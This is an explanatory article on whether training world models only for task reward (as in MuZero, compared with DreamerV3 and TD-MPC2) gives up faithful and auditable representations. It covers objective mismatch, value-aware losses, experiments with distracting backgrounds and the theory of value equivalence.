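# Does training world models for task success cost us faithful and auditable representations?

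## What does it mean to train a world model for task success?

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen if an agent takes given actions. World models are used in reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error against a numerical score. An agent with a good world model can compare actions by simulating them, so it needs fewer real trials. Engineers can train the model to describe its environment accurately, or only to support decisions that score well. In the second case, the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the score. This approach has produced some very strong agents, but it worries researchers who hope to keep AI systems safe by checking what their models predict, because the model may not make the predictions they need to check.

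### The parts of a planning agent

For example, a wheeled robot might carry parcels along hospital corridors to a drop-off point. The *state* at any moment includes the robot's position and speed, which doors are open, and where the people are. The robot has no direct access to the state. It gets an *observation*, here a camera image, which doesn't show what is around the corner. It then takes an *action*, a command to the wheels, and receives a *reward*, a number that its designers set here to 1 for a delivery and 0 at every other step. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick actions.

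The *value* of a state is the total future reward expected from it under a given policy, with later rewards discounted:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; \pi,\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delivery on the fifth action from now is worth $0.99^4 \approx 0.96$, and one on the hundredth about 0.37, so faster routes have higher value. A patient's drip stand by the wall affects value only if it delays the parcel.

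To plan, the robot needs to predict the results of its actions. Predicting camera images pixel by pixel is slow, so most systems work with a smaller representation. An *encoder* turns the observation into a *latent state*, a list of numbers that summarises the current situation. A dynamics network takes a latent state and a candidate action and predicts the next latent state. Other networks predict reward and value from latent states. A *decoder*, if the system has one, turns a latent state back into an observation.

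*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes a system for continuous control, such as walking and grasping, that plans in this way. At each moment the planner draws 512 candidate action sequences, each three steps long, and runs them through the model. It scores each sequence by adding the predicted rewards to the predicted value of the final state, which estimates the rewards beyond the third step. It then shifts its sampling towards the 64 best sequences and draws again. After about six rounds, the robot takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result, and plans again. Planning uses no decoder. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the decoder as an optional component with two uses, supplying an error signal during training and letting people view the simulated futures.

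### Three training signals

The information a latent state holds depends heavily on which errors the training penalises, and three well-known systems penalise different ones. Below, $x_t$ is the observation, $z_t$ is the latent state, and a hat marks a prediction.

**Reconstructing observations.** Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, present DreamerV3, the third version of an agent called Dreamer. Its world model minimises, summed over time steps,

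$$-\ln p(x_t \mid z_t) \;-\; \ln p(r_t \mid z_t) \;-\; \ln p(c_t \mid z_t) \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} \;+\; 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

The first three terms cover the image, the reward, and a flag $c_t$ for whether the episode continues, and each is small when the model gave high probability to what occurred. The other two measure the gap between the latent state the model predicted from the past and the one the encoder produces given the new image. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ moves the prediction towards the encoding, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$, at a tenth of the weight, moves the encoding towards the prediction. Both switch off once the gap is small, because otherwise the encoder could make prediction easy by encoding almost nothing.

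Dreamer is thus trained partly on reward, but the image term in its loss makes it an accuracy-trained model. The decoder has to reconstruct the image from the latent state, so all the information about the observation must pass through that state, as *MuDreamer* (2024) points out. Dreamer also uses its model differently from TD-MPC2, training a policy on simulated trajectories and doing no lookahead when it acts.

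**Predicting the next latent state, with reward and value.** TD-MPC2 minimises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \lambda^{t}\Big[\,20\,\big\|\hat z_{t+1} - \mathrm{sg}(e(x_{t+1}))\big\|^2 + 0.1\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat r_t, r_t) + 0.1\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat q_t, q_t)\Big]$$

where $e$ is the encoder, CE is cross-entropy (a measure of how badly a predicted distribution fits its target), and $\lambda = 0.5$ gives later steps less weight. The model encodes one observation, rolls forward through the recorded actions, and at each step compares its predicted latent state with the encoding of the observation that followed. The mark sg, for "stop-gradient", means that training treats that encoding as a fixed target. The value target $q_t$ is the reward just received plus the discounted value that the system itself estimates for the next state.

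TD-MPC2 is a latent-prediction model that also trains on reward. Reward and value supply two of the three terms in its loss, and the third penalizes errors in predicting its own next latent state. In a stretch of corridor where reward and value never change, the model is therefore still penalized for those errors. The latent term has by far the largest coefficient, 20 against 0.1, but the coefficients don't measure influence because a squared distance and a cross-entropy have different units. People often group TD-MPC2 with systems trained for the task alone because it has no decoder and no loss term for reconstructing images. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety problems, puts it in the same family as MuZero, which is discussed next.

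Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) note in *Bridging State and History Representations* that an encoder can satisfy the latent term perfectly by mapping every observation to the same constant. The term penalises failure to predict what the encoder has kept, but not the loss of what it has dropped, so other terms, here those for reward and value, have to make the encoder retain information.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, the standard example of a task-trained model. MuZero is trained to predict only reward, value and policy, and has three networks. The representation function $h$, or encoder, turns past observations (the last 32 frames in Atari, the last eight board positions in Go) into a latent state $z^0$. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and an action and returns a reward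 and the next latent state. The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and returns the state's value and a probability for each action.

To choose a move, MuZero runs Monte Carlo tree search. The search grows a tree of simulated action sequences, 800 of them per move in board games and 50 in Atari, favouring branches that $f$ and $g$ rate highly and that it has seldom visited. The share of visits that each first action collects becomes the policy. The training loss is

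$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\,\ell^{r}(u_{t+k}, r^{k}) + \ell^{v}(G_{t+k}, v^{k}) + \ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k}, p^{k})\Big] + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

Each $\ell$ compares a prediction made $k$ simulated steps ahead with its target. The targets are the reward $u$ actually received, a value target $G$, and the search's visit shares $\pi$. The last term only keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. Schrittwieser and colleagues set $K = 5$.

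Suppose the hospital robot used MuZero, and its log shows five actions (forward, forward, left, forward, forward) with a delivery on the fifth. One pass of training goes like this:

1. $h$ encodes the images up to the start of the stretch into $z^0$. The model gets no further image in this pass.
2. $f$ turns $z^0$ into action probabilities and a value. If 40 of the search's 50 simulations at that moment began with "forward", the target for "forward" is 0.8. The target for the value is the discounted reward in the log, 0.96. (In longer Atari episodes the target adds up ten real rewards and then inserts the search's own estimate for the rest. In board games it is the final result.)
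3. $g$ takes $z^0$ and the logged action "forward", and returns $z^1$ and a reward, whose target is 0. $f$ then makes its two predictions from $z^1$, and the value target has risen to 0.97, because delivery is one step nearer.
4. The same happens for the remaining actions, until at $k = 5$ the reward target is 1. Training sums the errors and passes them back along the whole chain, adjusting $f$, $g$ and $h$ together.

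MuZero's loss never compares $z^3$ with the image of the corridor that the robot had reached by then, whereas TD-MPC2 would encode that image and measure its distance from $z^3$. Two corridors that differ only in a drip stand can therefore share one latent state in MuZero without increasing the loss, provided they lead to the same rewards, values and moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues intended this freedom, writing that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate ...". MuZero's search can even continue past the end of a game, into positions that do not exist, and training teaches the networks to keep predicting the same value there. The goal is usually called value equivalence, meaning that the model should give the same value updates as the real environment, even if it gets other things wrong.

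| What the world model's loss scores | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observation | yes | no | no |
| Its own next latent state | yes | yes | no |
| Reward | yes | yes | yes, except in board games |
| Value | no, a separate network learns it | yes | yes |
| The agent's choice of action | no, a separate network learns it | no, a separate network learns it | yes |
| Kind of model | accuracy-trained | latent-prediction | task-trained |

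Ni and colleagues proved that the underlying requirements can be ordered from strongest to weakest. An encoder that keeps enough information to predict reward and the next observation also keeps enough to predict reward and its own next latent state, and an encoder that does that keeps enough to work out the best achievable values. The reverse need not hold. Ni and colleagues place the original TD-MPC at the middle level. For MuZero, they list only the value and reward conditions and mark the kind of representation it learns as "unknown". The theorem applies to encoders that meet each condition exactly, which trained networks do only roughly, so it ranks the requirements of the three losses but doesn't show what information any particular network has kept.

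### Faithful and auditable

A model is *faithful* if its predictions match the environment on the facts a stated question depends on, including for actions the agent would not normally take. The definition needs a stated question because no model matches the world on everything. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the example of an atmospheric model that captures what weather forecasting needs and leaves out the rest. The definition includes unusual actions because a planner will consider them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, distinguish predicting what tends to follow an action in the recorded data from predicting what would follow if somebody set the action from outside. If the hospital robot has always slowed down on wet floors, a model can predict its logs perfectly and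 still be wrong about what would happen at full speed.

A model is *auditable* if a person or program can read its predictions, test them against reality and challenge them. This requirement is separate from predicting well, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) treats it that way, calling for models that are "not only predictive but also formally analyzable".

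A model can easily be faithful or auditable without being both. Suppose the robot's model has a decoder that produces sharp video, and the video shows a clean turn when the robot takes a wet corner at full speed. Anyone can watch the video, run the trial, and see the robot slide into the wall instead. That model is auditable but unfaithful, and Yu and colleagues warn that a strong video generator can be a poor model of its environment in this way. A model can also be faithful but not auditable. A latent state of 512 numbers, the default size in TD-MPC2, might track the drip stand exactly under every possible action, while nobody knows which combination of the numbers to read. An inspector could not tell that model from one that had discarded all information about the stand.

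Auditability also depends on the question being asked. MuZero's reward predictions are readable, and *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) checked them against the real environment, finding larger errors the further a policy strayed from the one that had gathered the data. We can therefore audit MuZero on reward and see where it stops being faithful, but we can't audit it on the drip stand, because it gives us nothing to read about it.

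Whether a world model has a decoder doesn't settle whether people can audit its representations. *LePlanner* (2026) describes decoders added after training, only so that people could look at latent states of 192 numbers. In a simple two-room environment, the decoder rebuilt unseen frames almost perfectly, so a wrong picture there points to a fault in the world model. In a block-pushing task, the decoder was good enough to locate the block and the pusher, but blur in the picture might have come from the decoder itself. *DSReg* (2026) proves that training can recover the world's separate variables without a decoder, so a monitor could inspect them one at a time. The proof assumes, among other things, that no two variables leave identical footprints in the observations.

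### The dispute over dropped detail

Many of the people who build these agents think dropping detail avoids waste. Schrittwieser and colleagues objected that earlier latent models spent most of their capacity on potentially irrelevant detail, and *TaskSense* (2026) adds that reconstruction can make an agent less robust when the background is distracting. Builders disagree even when they consider only the task. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that removing the decoder hurt policy learning, though other work had found that removing it helped planning. To an overseer, the same detail may be evidence. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. They require the world model to cover every potential future effect relevant to the safety specification,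 which states precisely which outcomes the system must avoid. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that the agent needs in order to choose safely. The drip stand is such a variable as long as the reward counts only parcels. A reward that penalized every harm an overseer might ask about would remove much of the disagreement, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that such specifications are hard to write without a substantial gap between what the designers specified and what they meant. Hansen and colleagues list misspecified rewards first among the risks of their own system.

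## What is gained when a model may ignore what reward does not depend on?

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) reports only a loose connection, on two simulated tasks, between how accurately a world model predicts and how well an agent performs when it plans with that model. Many researchers who build planning agents have assumed that a more accurate model leads to better decisions. But engineers train the model to predict accurately and then use it to choose actions that earn reward, and success at the first doesn't guarantee success at the second. The paper calls this problem *objective mismatch*, and it is the starting point of the argument for training models on what matters to the task. That argument is strong when the network is small or the observations are full of irrelevant movement, and much weaker elsewhere.

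### Accurate models that plan badly

Lambert and colleagues studied two tasks. In cartpole, the agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright, and in half cheetah, it makes a two-legged simulated animal run. They used an algorithm called PETS, which trains neural networks to predict the next state and then searches for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward. Training maximises *likelihood*, the probability the model assigns to the states that actually follow. They gathered 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models, measured the likelihood of each, and averaged the reward a planner earned with it over ten trials.

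A model can be accurate in some situations and poor in others, so they measured likelihood on three kinds of data. Expert data came from runs with very high reward. On-policy data came from PETS itself, at the end of a run that had solved the task. The third dataset covered the whole range of states and actions, including many that a competent agent would never encounter. A perfect link between accuracy and reward would give a correlation of 1. Lambert and colleagues found much less:

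| Data used to measure likelihood | Cartpole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| On-policy | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Whole range of states and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Accuracy over the whole range hardly predicted reward. Accuracy near the agent's own path predicted it better, though unevenly. The weak relationship was partly due to how accuracy was measured, since likelihood tracked reward more closely when it was computed over stretches of a trajectory instead of shuffled single steps.

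They also showed that reward could fall sharply without any drop in likelihood. They took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180, and changed only its last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters. An automated search looked for changes that lowered the reward, with a large penalty for any drop in likelihood. The altered model earned 98, and its likelihood was slightly higher than before. Its plans looked much like the original's except around one time step, where a small change in the predictions changed the outcome. The experiment shows that a good likelihood score doesn't guarantee a high reward, but not how often ordinary training produces a model like this one, because the search was set up to find it.

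There is a mathematical reason to expect accuracy to help, but it is weak in practice. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of remedies, give a bound on how wrong a model can be about total reward. If the agent follows the same policy that collected the data, the bound is

$$\big|J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

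Here $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in the real environment, $J_{\hat M}(\pi)$ is the same quantity in the learned model, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step, and $\epsilon$ is a ceiling on the model's average prediction error. A perfect model has $\epsilon = 0$ and estimates $J_M(\pi)$ exactly. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 100, but the factor in front of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ is about 14,000. Guaranteeing an estimate within one point of the truth would therefore require $\epsilon$ to be below about five billionths. Wei and colleagues point out that in complex environments a network of limited capacity may never reach zero error, even with unlimited data. In practice, then, one has to choose which errors to remove first.

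### Putting limited capacity where it counts

A loss that scores every pixel makes a network use its capacity on whatever fills the image, which is often background. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose model gets as much credit for reconstructing the leaves on nearby trees as for the traffic lights. In the hospital, posters and floor reflections take up far more of the robot's camera image than the light that shows whether a door is locked.

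Background detail can push out information that the task needs. *StarWM: Self-Supervised Trained Attention Routing for Robust World Models* (2026) tested DreamerV3 with probes, small classifiers that try to read a given fact from the latent state. When a shape stayed in one place on an empty background, the probes read all its task-relevant attributes with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell progressively as the background became more complex. The latent states still recorded the shape's position precisely, although position was irrelevant to the task.

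*Value-aware model learning*, which Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017, weights errors by their effect on value. Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give its loss, which in slightly different notation is

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\left[\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot|s,a)}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat p(\cdot|s,a)}[V(s')]\Big)^2\right]$$

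where $\mu$ is the distribution of recorded states and actions, $p$ gives the real probabilities of the next state $s'$, and $\hat p$ gives the model's. The loss compares the average value of the states that really follow with the average value of the states the model predicts. If it is zero, the model is value-equivalent to the environment for that value function.

Suppose the hospital robot's model places a drip stand one metre from its true position. It also places the robot ten centimetres off at a doorway, so it predicts that the robot will pass through when it will actually hit the frame. With squared distance as the loss, the drip stand error contributes 1 and the doorway error 0.01, so the drip stand counts a hundred times as much in training. But suppose the stand has no effect on value, while hitting the frame lowers value from 0.95 to 0.60. The value-aware loss is then 0 for the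 stand and $0.35^2 \approx 0.12$ for the doorway.

The idea is hard to apply because nobody knows the value function when training starts. The original method guards against the worst value function in a chosen class, but finding that worst case is hard with neural networks. A later version uses the agent's current estimate instead, and Voelcker and colleagues found that this could fail badly. In a simple task where the agent swings a pendulum upright, a small neural network fitted the first value estimate well, then diverged as soon as that estimate changed. It had learned to predict states that the pendulum couldn't reach, where an untrained value estimate happened to give the right number.

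Their own method, VaGraM, keeps the real next state as its target and changes only the weights:

$$\sum_i \sum_d \left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_d}\bigg|_{s'_i}\right)^{2}\big(\hat s'_{i,d} - s'_{i,d}\big)^2$$

The first sum runs over recorded transitions and the second over the numbers that describe a state. The loss penalizes an error in one of these numbers heavily if a small change in that number would change the value sharply, and almost not at all if it wouldn't. VaGraM still learns to predict states, with more weight on some parts than others, so it is not task-trained in the strict sense.

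Voelcker and colleagues tested VaGraM on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, against the same algorithm with a model trained for likelihood. With a full-sized network of four layers and 200 units per layer, they saw no difference. With two layers of 64 units, the likelihood-trained model couldn't keep the robot upright even briefly, while VaGraM kept almost all its original reward. They then returned to the original task and added irrelevant numbers to the robot's observations. Both methods worked with 5 of these, VaGraM did significantly better with 15, and neither could reliably stabilise the robot with 20. With 20, there wasn't enough data for the value estimate to separate relevant numbers from irrelevant ones. A loss that uses the value function to determine what matters is limited by the accuracy of the agent's value estimate, which is lowest early in training.

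Wei and colleagues sort 46 papers on objective mismatch into four groups, which depart from accuracy to different degrees:

- *Distribution correction* mostly keeps the prediction of next states but gives more weight to data that are relevant to the current policy.
- *Control-as-inference* trains model and policy together on a single probabilistic objective. In one such method, called Mismatched-No-More, the model learned to predict transitions towards high-value states. This seems to have sped up learning, but it also means that the model is optimistic by design.
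- *Value equivalence* includes value-aware losses and MuZero.
- *Differentiable planning* runs the planner inside the training process, so that errors on the task adjust the model directly. One example, Optimal Model Design, beat likelihood training on cartpole and one other simulated task when its designers restricted the network or added distracting inputs, the same conditions that favoured VaGraM.

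### What MuZero achieved

Methods like VaGraM change which errors count, whereas MuZero has no loss for states or observations. It remains the best-known demonstration that a strong planner can do without one. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero in Go, although the earlier system had the rules built in and used a larger network (20 blocks of layers instead of 16). MuZero also matched AlphaZero's superhuman level in chess and shogi. Its model still worked in searches much longer than those used in training. With up to ten seconds of search time per move in Go, compared with about a tenth of a second in training, MuZero played as well as AlphaZero did with a perfect simulator.

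Before MuZero, planning with a learned model had done worse than other methods on Atari video games. On a scale where a human tester scores 100%, MuZero's median over 57 games was 2,041%. The previous best system, R2D2, used no world model and had reached 1,921% with nearly twice as much game experience. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the games. The best earlier agent with a world model, SimPLe, predicted the pixels of future frames, and MuZero beat it in every game on which the researchers compared the two. A version of MuZero designed to learn from less experience reached a median of 731% after 200 million frames, compared with 431% for the best comparable agent without a model.

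These results show that an agent can plan at a superhuman level with a model that wasn't trained to describe its environment, but not how much of that success came from leaving the description out. SimPLe also differed from MuZero in its networks and in how it used its model, and the MuZero paper didn't report a version that was also trained to reconstruct observations. Planning contributed less in Atari than in Go. In Atari, performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move, and MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following its policy network without looking ahead.

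### Moving backgrounds

More recent experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the loss. The Distracting Control Suite adds natural video backgrounds, changes in the agent's colours, and camera movement to standard simulated control tasks. Freed and colleagues used it to test VIBES, a method that replaces Dreamer's reconstruction loss with two other terms. One trains the latent state to predict reward. The other compares a prediction of the next latent state made from the current one with a prediction made by a second network from the whole history of observations. If the second prediction is better, the encoder has dropped something that the next latent state depends on, and training pushes the encoder to keep it.

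This loss doesn't penalise the encoder for also keeping the background. Freed and colleagues discourage that separately by adding a fixed amount of noise to the latent state, which limits how much information it can hold. Recording the background video doesn't lower the loss, so the limited capacity favours leaving it out.

They also trained the same architecture with a reconstruction loss. The scores below are averages over five training runs, on background videos that the agents hadn't seen:

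| Task | VIBES | Same architecture, reconstruction | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 844 | 144 | 103 |
| Swing up a cartpole | 696 | 543 | 339 |
| Run (cheetah) | 489 | 469 | 309 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 670 | 347 | 33 |
| Reach a target | 930 | 360 | 332 |
| Walk (walker) | 574 | 639 | 547 |
| Mean | 701 | 417 | 277 |

The first two columns compare the losses more directly, because DreamerV3 also differs from VIBES in architecture. Reconstruction nearly matched VIBES on running and had the higher average on walking, although the uncertainty ranges for walking overlap. Freed and colleagues leave open why reconstruction remains competitive on some tasks. VIBES also learned faster and earned more reward than both reconstruction-based agents on a simulated swimmer with 100 links, where the observations are lists of 401 numbers rather than images.

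VIBES is a latent-prediction model that also trains on reward, so these results don't show what a strictly task-trained model would do, but they suggest why reward belongs in the loss. The gains were among the largest on the reaching task, where the target appears in a random place. Freed and colleagues suggest that many competing methods concentrate on what the agent's actions can change, and therefore represent the target poorly. VIBES has to represent the target's position because it determines the reward.

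*TaskSense* is still an accuracy-trained model, but its reconstruction loss covers only part of the image. It divides the image into an 8-by-8 grid, learns which squares to attend to, and reconstructs only those. To keep it from ignoring everything, a further loss trains it to infer the agent's action from consecutive images. In the paper's own test, where the background changed to an unrelated picture at every step, TaskSense averaged 490 across six tasks, compared with 397 for DreamerV3.

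Nearly all of that advantage came from three tasks: cheetah running (402 against 267), walker walking (894 against 738) and walker running (531 against 286). Both agents made the walker stand almost perfectly, and both failed at hopping and at swinging up the cartpole. TaskSense's cartpole score fell from 865 with a plain background to 140.

### Removing the decoder when there are no distractions

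Earlier Dreamer variants without a decoder did poorly on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft in which an agent has to explore, gather materials and make tools. MuDreamer scored 7.3% and DreamerPro 4.7%, against 14.5% for Dreamer. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) removed the reconstruction loss from DreamerV3 and trained the model to predict the encoder's output for the next image. Its agent scored 16.2%, though the difference from Dreamer is small enough to be chance ($p = 0.10$).

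Dreamer still earned more total reward than Dreamer-CDP, 11.7 against 9.8. The two measures can rank agents differently because the Crafter score favours breadth. Reaching a new achievement in 1% of episodes raises the score more than improving an old one from 90% to 100%. Dreamer-CDP was therefore about as good as Dreamer at unlocking different achievements. The strongest result that Hauri and Zenke cite, 19.4%, came from a version of Dreamer that kept reconstruction and chose more carefully which past experience to train on.

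In the most informative experiments on Dreamer-CDP, a latent-prediction model, Hauri and Zenke removed parts of it. When they stopped the reward predictor from shaping the rest of the model, the score fell only from 16.2% to 12.7%. When they removed the new prediction loss instead, it fell to 3.2%. That left Dreamer without reconstruction, trained on reward, on whether the episode continues, and on Dreamer's usual comparison of predicted and encoded latent states. Those signals taught the model too little in Crafter, where rewards are rare. Most of Dreamer-CDP's success came from learning to predict what its encoder recorded, whether or not reward depended on it. The result is good evidence that an agent can do without a decoder, but much weaker evidence that it benefits from ignoring what reward doesn't depend on.

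### How large the gain is, and where it disappears

On the control tasks with distractions, VIBES scored 68% higher on average than the same architecture trained to reconstruct, and TaskSense scored 23% higher than DreamerV3. Without the distractions, TaskSense lost its advantage, averaging 708 on its six tasks against DreamerV3's 777. The TaskSense paper describes this as matching Dreamer, which is fair for four of the tasks, but TaskSense fell well behind on cheetah running (755 against 885) and walker running (474 against 724). The way it chooses what to attend to may be the reason, since the paper acknowledges that the details that reveal an agent's actions aren't always the ones that matter for long-term reward.

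Success on a simple problem doesn't always carry over to a harder one. Wei and colleagues describe a method that trains the model to give the right policy updates instead of the right values. It did substantially better than likelihood training on a simple control problem with irrelevant inputs added. On more complex simulated robots, it only matched likelihood training, with or without the irrelevant inputs.

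A larger network can also perform about as well without ignoring the background, at least when the background doesn't move. Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on two robot-arm tasks set in front of photographed rooms, which changed between episodes but not within them. VIBES, with 3.3 million learned parameters, scored 562 at lifting a cube and 757 at turning a tap. DreamerV3, with 10.5 million, scored 607 and 851, and neither difference was statistically significant. A DreamerV3 with only 0.7 million parameters scored 435 and 105. The larger DreamerV3 had enough capacity to do the tasks even though it plainly used some of it to represent the rooms. About 41% of the latent states most similar to a given one came from the same room, compared with 8% or less for VIBES.

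On tasks like these, ignoring the background allows a network a third of the size, but a builder who can run the larger one can keep the description of the background with no measurable loss of reward. Extra capacity helped less against moving video. A DreamerV3 of the same larger size averaged 277 on the Distracting Control Suite, where VIBES reached 701. Freed and colleagues describe their method as a trade-off that brings robustness at small scale but limits reuse when the reward changes. They contrast it with large models such as the latest Dreamer, which learn general representations from unlabelled video but need far more parameters and data.

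## What can such a model leave out without losing reward?

A model trained only on reward and value can leave out any fact that doesn't affect the values its planner uses. It can even predict physically impossible movements and still lead to the best decisions. This becomes a problem when someone later needs a fact that reward never depended on, such as whether a vase is in the robot's way. However, the theory only shows what a model can lose without penalty, and trained networks often keep more.

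### Value equivalence

Many planning methods estimate values by repeating a calculation called the *Bellman update*. It takes any function $v$ that gives each state a number, and replaces each number with the expected reward for the next action plus the discounted number of the state that follows:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s),\; s'\sim p(\cdot|s,a)}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

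Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(\cdot|s,a)$ gives the probabilities of the next state. If a planner keeps repeating the update for one policy, its value estimates converge to that policy's true values, whatever the initial estimates were. A learned model has its own estimates of $r$ and $p$, and therefore its own update, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judge models by these updates alone. For a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, the class of value-equivalent models is

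$$\mathcal{M}(\Pi,\mathcal{V}) = \big\{\tilde m : \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \;\text{ for all } \pi\in\Pi,\; v\in\mathcal{V}\big\}$$

The condition compares only the averages of $v$ over the next states. If every $v$ in the set gives two corridors the same number, a model can predict that the robot enters the wrong one and still meet the condition. All models in the class work equally well for planning with those policies and functions, so Grimm and colleagues suggest choosing between them on other grounds, such as which is simplest to learn. The planning method in *VPFlow* (2026) uses this freedom deliberately. Its predicted states need only have the right value for the current goal, and don't have to match the states that really follow.

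Adding a policy or a function to its set can remove models from the class but never add any. Each pair of a policy and a function contributes one equation per state, and a model must satisfy all of these equations to belong to the class.

With enough equations, only the true environment is left. Take the policy that always chooses action $a$, and a function that is 1 in a single state $s^*$ and 0 everywhere else. The update then gives

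$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, p(s^*|s,a)$$

Consider a model that must give the same one-step Bellman backup as the environment for every value function. For the function that is 0 everywhere, the backup is just the reward $r(s,a)$. For the function that is 1 at a state $s^*$ and 0 elsewhere, the backup is the reward plus the discounted probability of reaching $s^*$ from $s$ after action $a$. A model that matches the environment on both must therefore have the right probability of that transition. Repeating this for every action and every pair of states fixes all the rewards and transition probabilities. If the network can't represent the true environment exactly, no model it can represent will meet this requirement.

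Grimm and colleagues also calculated how quickly the class shrinks. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and known rewards, $m$ policies and $k$ functions leave at most

$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\big)$$

of the model's numbers undetermined. In a building with 10 rooms and 4 actions, 360 numbers describe the transitions. Four policies and five functions leave up to 200 of them free, while four policies and ten functions leave none. The policies and functions have to be independent of each other, because a function that is a weighted sum of others in the set adds no new constraint. Pinning down the environment takes as many functions as there are states, which is out of reach for a robot with a camera, where the number of possible states is astronomical.

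### Why the class can stay large for all policies

In practice, the functions a planner works with are mostly value functions or estimates of them, and these are a small part of all possible functions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore introduced a weaker condition. A model is *properly value-equivalent* for a set of policies if each of those policies has the same value in the model as in the environment:

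$$\mathcal{M}^\infty(\Pi) = \big\{\tilde m : \tilde V^\pi = V^\pi \;\text{ for all } \pi\in\Pi\big\}$$

The infinity sign refers to the number of updates. If we compare the results after $k$ updates instead of one, the effect of the starting function is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a difference of 1 at the start shrinks to about 0.005 after 50 updates. In the limit the starting function has no effect, so we only have to choose the policies.

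Ordinary value equivalence tests a model on every pairing of a policy with a function in the set. The proper version tests each policy only with its own value function, which can leave many models in the class even when every policy is included. Suppose the hospital robot's last move before the drop-off point knocks over a drip stand, and the episode then ends. No reward can follow, so the end state has a value of 0 under every policy, whether the stand is upright or on the floor. A model that always predicts an upright stand therefore has the right values for all policies. A function that is 1 for "upright" and 0 for "on the floor" would expose the error, but it isn't the value function of any policy.

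One of the constructions that Grimm and colleagues use in their proofs shows that a model can get every movement wrong and still predict values correctly. Suppose a robot circulates through three rooms, has only one action, and earns 1 each time it leaves the third room. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values of the three rooms are about 2.99, 3.32 and 3.69. Now take a model in which the robot never moves and instead receives a tenth of its room's value at every step (0.299, 0.332 or 0.369). The discounted total from each room equals that room's true value, and there is only one policy because there is only one action, so the model is properly value-equivalent. MuZero's loss would penalise this model in Atari games, because it scores the reward at each step as well as the value.

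Grimm and colleagues found less extreme errors in an experiment. They trained models of Four Rooms, a small grid world, to be properly value-equivalent for all policies, then picked one model at random and simulated the best policy in it. The simulated agent made many diagonal moves, which the real environment forbids. These errors must balance out, because every policy still has the right value, but anyone who used the simulation to predict the agent's path would be misled.

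These omissions don't harm planning. If every policy has the same value in the model as in reality, the best policy in the model is also the best in reality. The values only need to match for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. He et al. note that, among classes of models defined by which policies' values they match, this is the largest that guarantees optimal planning. If the values may differ for even one deterministic policy, the guarantee fails, because that policy might be the only optimal one.

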